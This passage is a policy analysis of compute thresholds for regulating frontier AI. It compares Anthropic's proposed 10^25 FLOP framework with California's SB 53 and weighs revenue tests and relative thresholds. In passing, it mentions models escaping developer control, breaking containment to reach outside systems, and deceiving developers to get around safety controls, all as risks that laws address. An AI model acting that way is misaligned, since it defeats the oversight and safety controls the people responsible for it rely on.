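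The figure of 10^27 fits the highest outside estimates for GPT-6 Astra, but most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some at the frontier, took less than a tenth of that. Those frontier models are therefore less than ten times above 10^25, and a threshold at 10^27 might cover no released model. Sacks's distance argument is good evidence that a threshold at 10^25 will cover many models behind the frontier, but poor evidence that a much higher one would cover every frontier model.

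His cost argument is weak today for independent developers, few of whom can spend the $18 million to $25 million that a run of 10^25 FLOP costs. The argument gets stronger as chips get cheaper. If the computation that a dollar buys keeps doubling every two years, the same run will cost $9 million to $13 million by the end of 2028. The argument in his October post depends heavily on the word "eventually", which the forecast of 165 models supports.

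Sacks and others in Silicon Valley had earlier accused Anthropic of seeking rules that protect it from competition. Amodei replied in August that whether regulation entrenches big companies "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of", according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). He added that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies down. The details of Anthropic's proposal are therefore a better test of the accusation than its compute figure alone.

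### Anthropic's case for 10^25

Anthropic used to accept the higher threshold. In 2025 it endorsed California's SB 53, partly because the bill focused on large companies. It called the bill's threshold of 10^26 FLOP "an acceptable starting point" but warned that some powerful models might fall below it. By December 2026, Anthropic itself had built powerful models that did.

The June framework covers developers of models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, provided the developer also has annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research and development budget above $1 billion. Its duties are heavier than California's. Covered developers would test for four kinds of catastrophic risk, publish a risk report at least every six months, hire an independent evaluator and maintain a security programme against theft. The framework also says that the compute needed for a dangerous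 model may fall, and that a capability threshold may make sense later.

Under Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to an Anthropic spokesperson quoted in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and that the bill would override some state laws. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part on state laws.

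Sacks attacked the draft for covering too many companies, while safety advocates said it did too little to regulate the companies it covered. The main complaints in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) are that evaluators could certify themselves and that a dangerous model would be very hard to block, and lowering the compute threshold would not address either one.

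### The Hugging Face intrusion and the California review

Sam McCandlish of Anthropic gave the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face as an example of what a threshold of 10^26 FLOP leaves out. The example supports a lower threshold, but even for models above the threshold, SB 53 requires reports only of certain incidents. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists them: death or injury caused by theft of a model's parameters or by loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. A break-in at another company that injures nobody may meet none of these conditions.

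In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi argues that the federal draft has a similar gap. The Hugging Face intrusion would have triggered nothing, on this reading, because it caused neither $1 billion in damage nor 50 deaths. That overstates the gap if Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, is right that the draft requires developers to report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. The intrusion would still not have met the damage thresholds for blocking the model.

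California responded to the summer's incidents on 18 November 2026, when Governor Newsom released the recommendations of four outside experts. Supporters of wider coverage can cite them, but they don't clearly support a particular lower threshold. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout development and a state power to order emergency shutdowns. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* also reports a proposed deadline of 48 hours, instead of 15 days, for reporting critical safety incidents. Neither account lists a new training-compute threshold among the proposals.

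One recommendation uses compute differently, by requiring developers to disclose how much of it they use to automate AI development. A company could build a series of models with less than 10^26 FLOP each while using far more than that to have AI systems search for better methods. The disclosure would reveal this work, which the training total would not include.

### What a size test settles

The second condition in Anthropic's framework answers much of Sacks's objection about small firms, because it exempts any company that earns less than $500 million from AI and spends less than $1 billion on research, no matter how large its model is. In California, anyone who trains a model above 10^26 FLOP has at least the lighter duties (see the table).

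| Developer | Model (FLOP) | California SB 53 | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company with $2 billion in AI revenue | 5 × 10^25 | No duties for this model | Covered |
| The same company | 2 × 10^26 | Full duties | Covered |
| Start-up with $50 million in revenue and $200 million in research spending | 2 × 10^26 | Lighter duties | Not covered |
| Start-up with $50 million in revenue and $2 billion in research spending | 2 × 10^26 | Lighter duties | Covered |
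| Retailer with $1 billion in sales, little of it from AI, and $300 million in research spending | 2 × 10^26 | Full duties | Not covered |

Anthropic's proposal therefore has a lower compute threshold than California's law but covers fewer kinds of company. If a federal law based on the proposal replaced the state laws, the first start-up in the table would no longer have its current duties, so it is hard to see the proposal as an attack on start-ups.

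The framework adjusts the $500 million for inflation, but this doesn't fully address Sacks's worry about the future, because AI revenues may grow much faster than prices. A start-up that earns $60 million from AI and doubles its revenue every year passes $500 million in just over three years.

How a law treats borrowed models matters even more, because many software companies fine-tune a model that someone else trained. If the original developer's operations counted towards the 10^25 threshold, a successful software company could meet both conditions without doing a large training run, and Sacks's prediction about Silicon Valley would become much more realistic. California avoids this by requiring the developer itself to have used, or to plan to use, the threshold amount of compute. A federal bill at 10^25 would need an equally clear rule.

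A size test also creates a jump in costs for companies that cross the line. If compliance costs $10 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue pays 2% of it, while one with $50 billion pays 0.02%. The burden on competition shifts from start-ups to the mid-sized companies most likely to challenge the leaders. Legislators could soften the jump by phasing in the duties.

Other American proposals also spare small firms. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the Great American AI Act draft keeps the 10^26 threshold but adds a revenue condition even for ordinary frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act reserves its full licensing scheme for companies with very large revenue and AI spending, according to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*. California legislators likewise narrowed SB 53 by raising its revenue figure. They also excluded foundation models below the compute threshold to address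 opposition, according to the California Assembly (2025) analysis.

If a law exempts small firms, the choice between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP mostly determines how many of the large companies' models it covers. The lower threshold then does little harm to competition and also covers models like most of this year's Claude releases. But Anthropic's framework, which exempts small firms, is weaker than a plain compute threshold at the same level if a small company builds a dangerous model cheaply.

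### A threshold tied to the largest run

A frontier-relative threshold is a fraction of the largest training run to date. At one tenth, it would have been 5 × 10^24 FLOP in 2023, based on the estimate Kumar and Manning use for Google's Gemini Ultra. Today it would be about 10^26, which happens to match the American threshold.

Kumar and Manning's median of 14 to 16 models a year is within the range of 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues recommend, so one tenth of the largest run looks like a good first choice. But the 90% interval runs from 6 to 35, and much of that spread comes from how concentrated the industry is. By the rough formula, if the largest run takes half of the year's training compute, only about five models are within a factor of ten of it, and the threshold would have to drop to about 1/1,800 of the largest run to cover 15. If the largest run takes 5%, 46 models are within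 a factor of ten of it, and the threshold would have to rise to about half of the largest run to cover only 15. A regulator with a target number of models therefore has to adjust the fraction as well as the number of operations.

A rule that covers only the top 20 models also has to define what counts as a model. Anthropic released at least four Claude models between June and September 2026. If other leading companies did the same, five companies could fill all 20 places, and the rule wouldn't cover the sixth-best developer. Counting model families or developers would avoid this.

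The more serious problem is that a relative threshold doesn't account for how dangerous the exempt models have become. In the earlier example, the threshold reaches 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP at the end of 2028. By then, training methods will be about seven times as efficient, so a model just below the threshold would perform like one trained today with 1.8 × 10^28 FLOP, or 18 times the largest known run. With threefold growth in training runs, that figure would still be about six times the largest run. If today's best models need safety testing, a rule that exempts much better ones is hard to defend.

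That objection has less force in the EU than in the American states, because the European Commission can raise its threshold and still designate a model below it for its capabilities. State regulators have no such power, so raising the number in a state law would exempt every model below it from the frontier rules. Erben and colleagues' target is a sensible way to match the number of automatic notifications to the staff available to read them, provided that somebody also looks for dangerous models below the threshold.

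### The cost in legal certainty

Moving the threshold reduces the advance notice that makes compute attractive as a trigger. Suppose a company begins a run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP in March, when the threshold is 10^26, and the regulator lowers it to 5 × 10^25 in June, before training ends. The company then has duties it should have met before training began. Raising the threshold during a run avoids this problem because it can only release a company from duties. The regulator could apply reductions only to runs that start after a notice period, but companies would then rush to start runs before the deadline.

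A threshold that automatically follows the largest training run is also hard to set, because hardly anyone knows how large that run is. An outside estimate with a factor-of-ten range is too imprecise to set the threshold. The regulator would need confidential reports from the leading developers, and if it published a threshold equal to a tenth of the largest run, anyone could calculate that run's size.

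If the threshold were set at one-tenth of the largest training run, a single company that trained a model with 10^28 FLOP would raise it to 10^27 and probably exempt every competing model, although none of them had become safer. Basing the threshold on the average of the five largest runs from different developers would reduce this effect and hide any one company's total. The regulator could then announce one number each January and keep it for the year.

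Lawmakers could instead write future increases into the statute, for example a doubling every year. Everyone would know the number in advance, but it would rest on a forecast, and training compute doesn't grow steadily. For example, GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. A legal test based on a ranking of the 10 to 20 most advanced models would offer the least certainty, because a competitor's release could change a model's legal status at any time, so Erben and colleagues' target is better used to choose a number than as the legal test.

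### Who should change the number

In comments on California's 2025 policy report, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argued that lawmakers need some threshold and that any threshold will become obsolete. It concluded that legal definitions should be quick and easy to update, and should be updated regularly. It also preferred compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer.

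American legislatures have mostly kept the power to change the threshold for themselves. A Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would set the threshold at 10^26 operations and let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes this as lawmakers reserving the right to recalibrate as algorithms improve. But Congress has yet to enact any compute threshold, so one that needs a new vote for each change would probably stay at its original level.

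An agency could act faster, which worries the industry. According to thezvi, early critics of the FRONTIER Act accepted that it would not stop developers from releasing open models, but objected that the regulator could move the thresholds. A hostile administration could use that power to bring companies or products it disliked under the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who would regulate developers based on their research spending, expect even a well-meaning agency to have difficulty updating the criteria.

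Anthropic's framework takes a middle position by having an agency review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year, after consulting industry, academics and civil society, with procedural and judicial safeguards against abuse. The leaked bill seems more rigid. Hashim reports that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what makes a model safe, so only Congress could strengthen those rules. If the compute figure is equally fixed, a bill that starts at 10^25 could be as outdated in three years as the state laws are now.

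A legislature could limit the agency's discretion without removing it by setting a range, such as 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP, requiring the agency to publish its reasons, and limiting each change to a factor of three. Companies would then know in advance the strictest threshold they could face. The EU has a similar arrangement, in which the Commission can change its threshold unless the European Parliament or the Council objects.

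Whoever sets the threshold will need evidence about models on both sides of it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about AI risks for future laws. But the law's reports come from developers of models above 10^26, so they contain little about the models that only a lower threshold would cover. California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendation on the law's definitions by 1 January 2027, and legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December. Asking the large developers for the training compute and test results of their smaller models would give the department and legislators a better basis for choosing a threshold.
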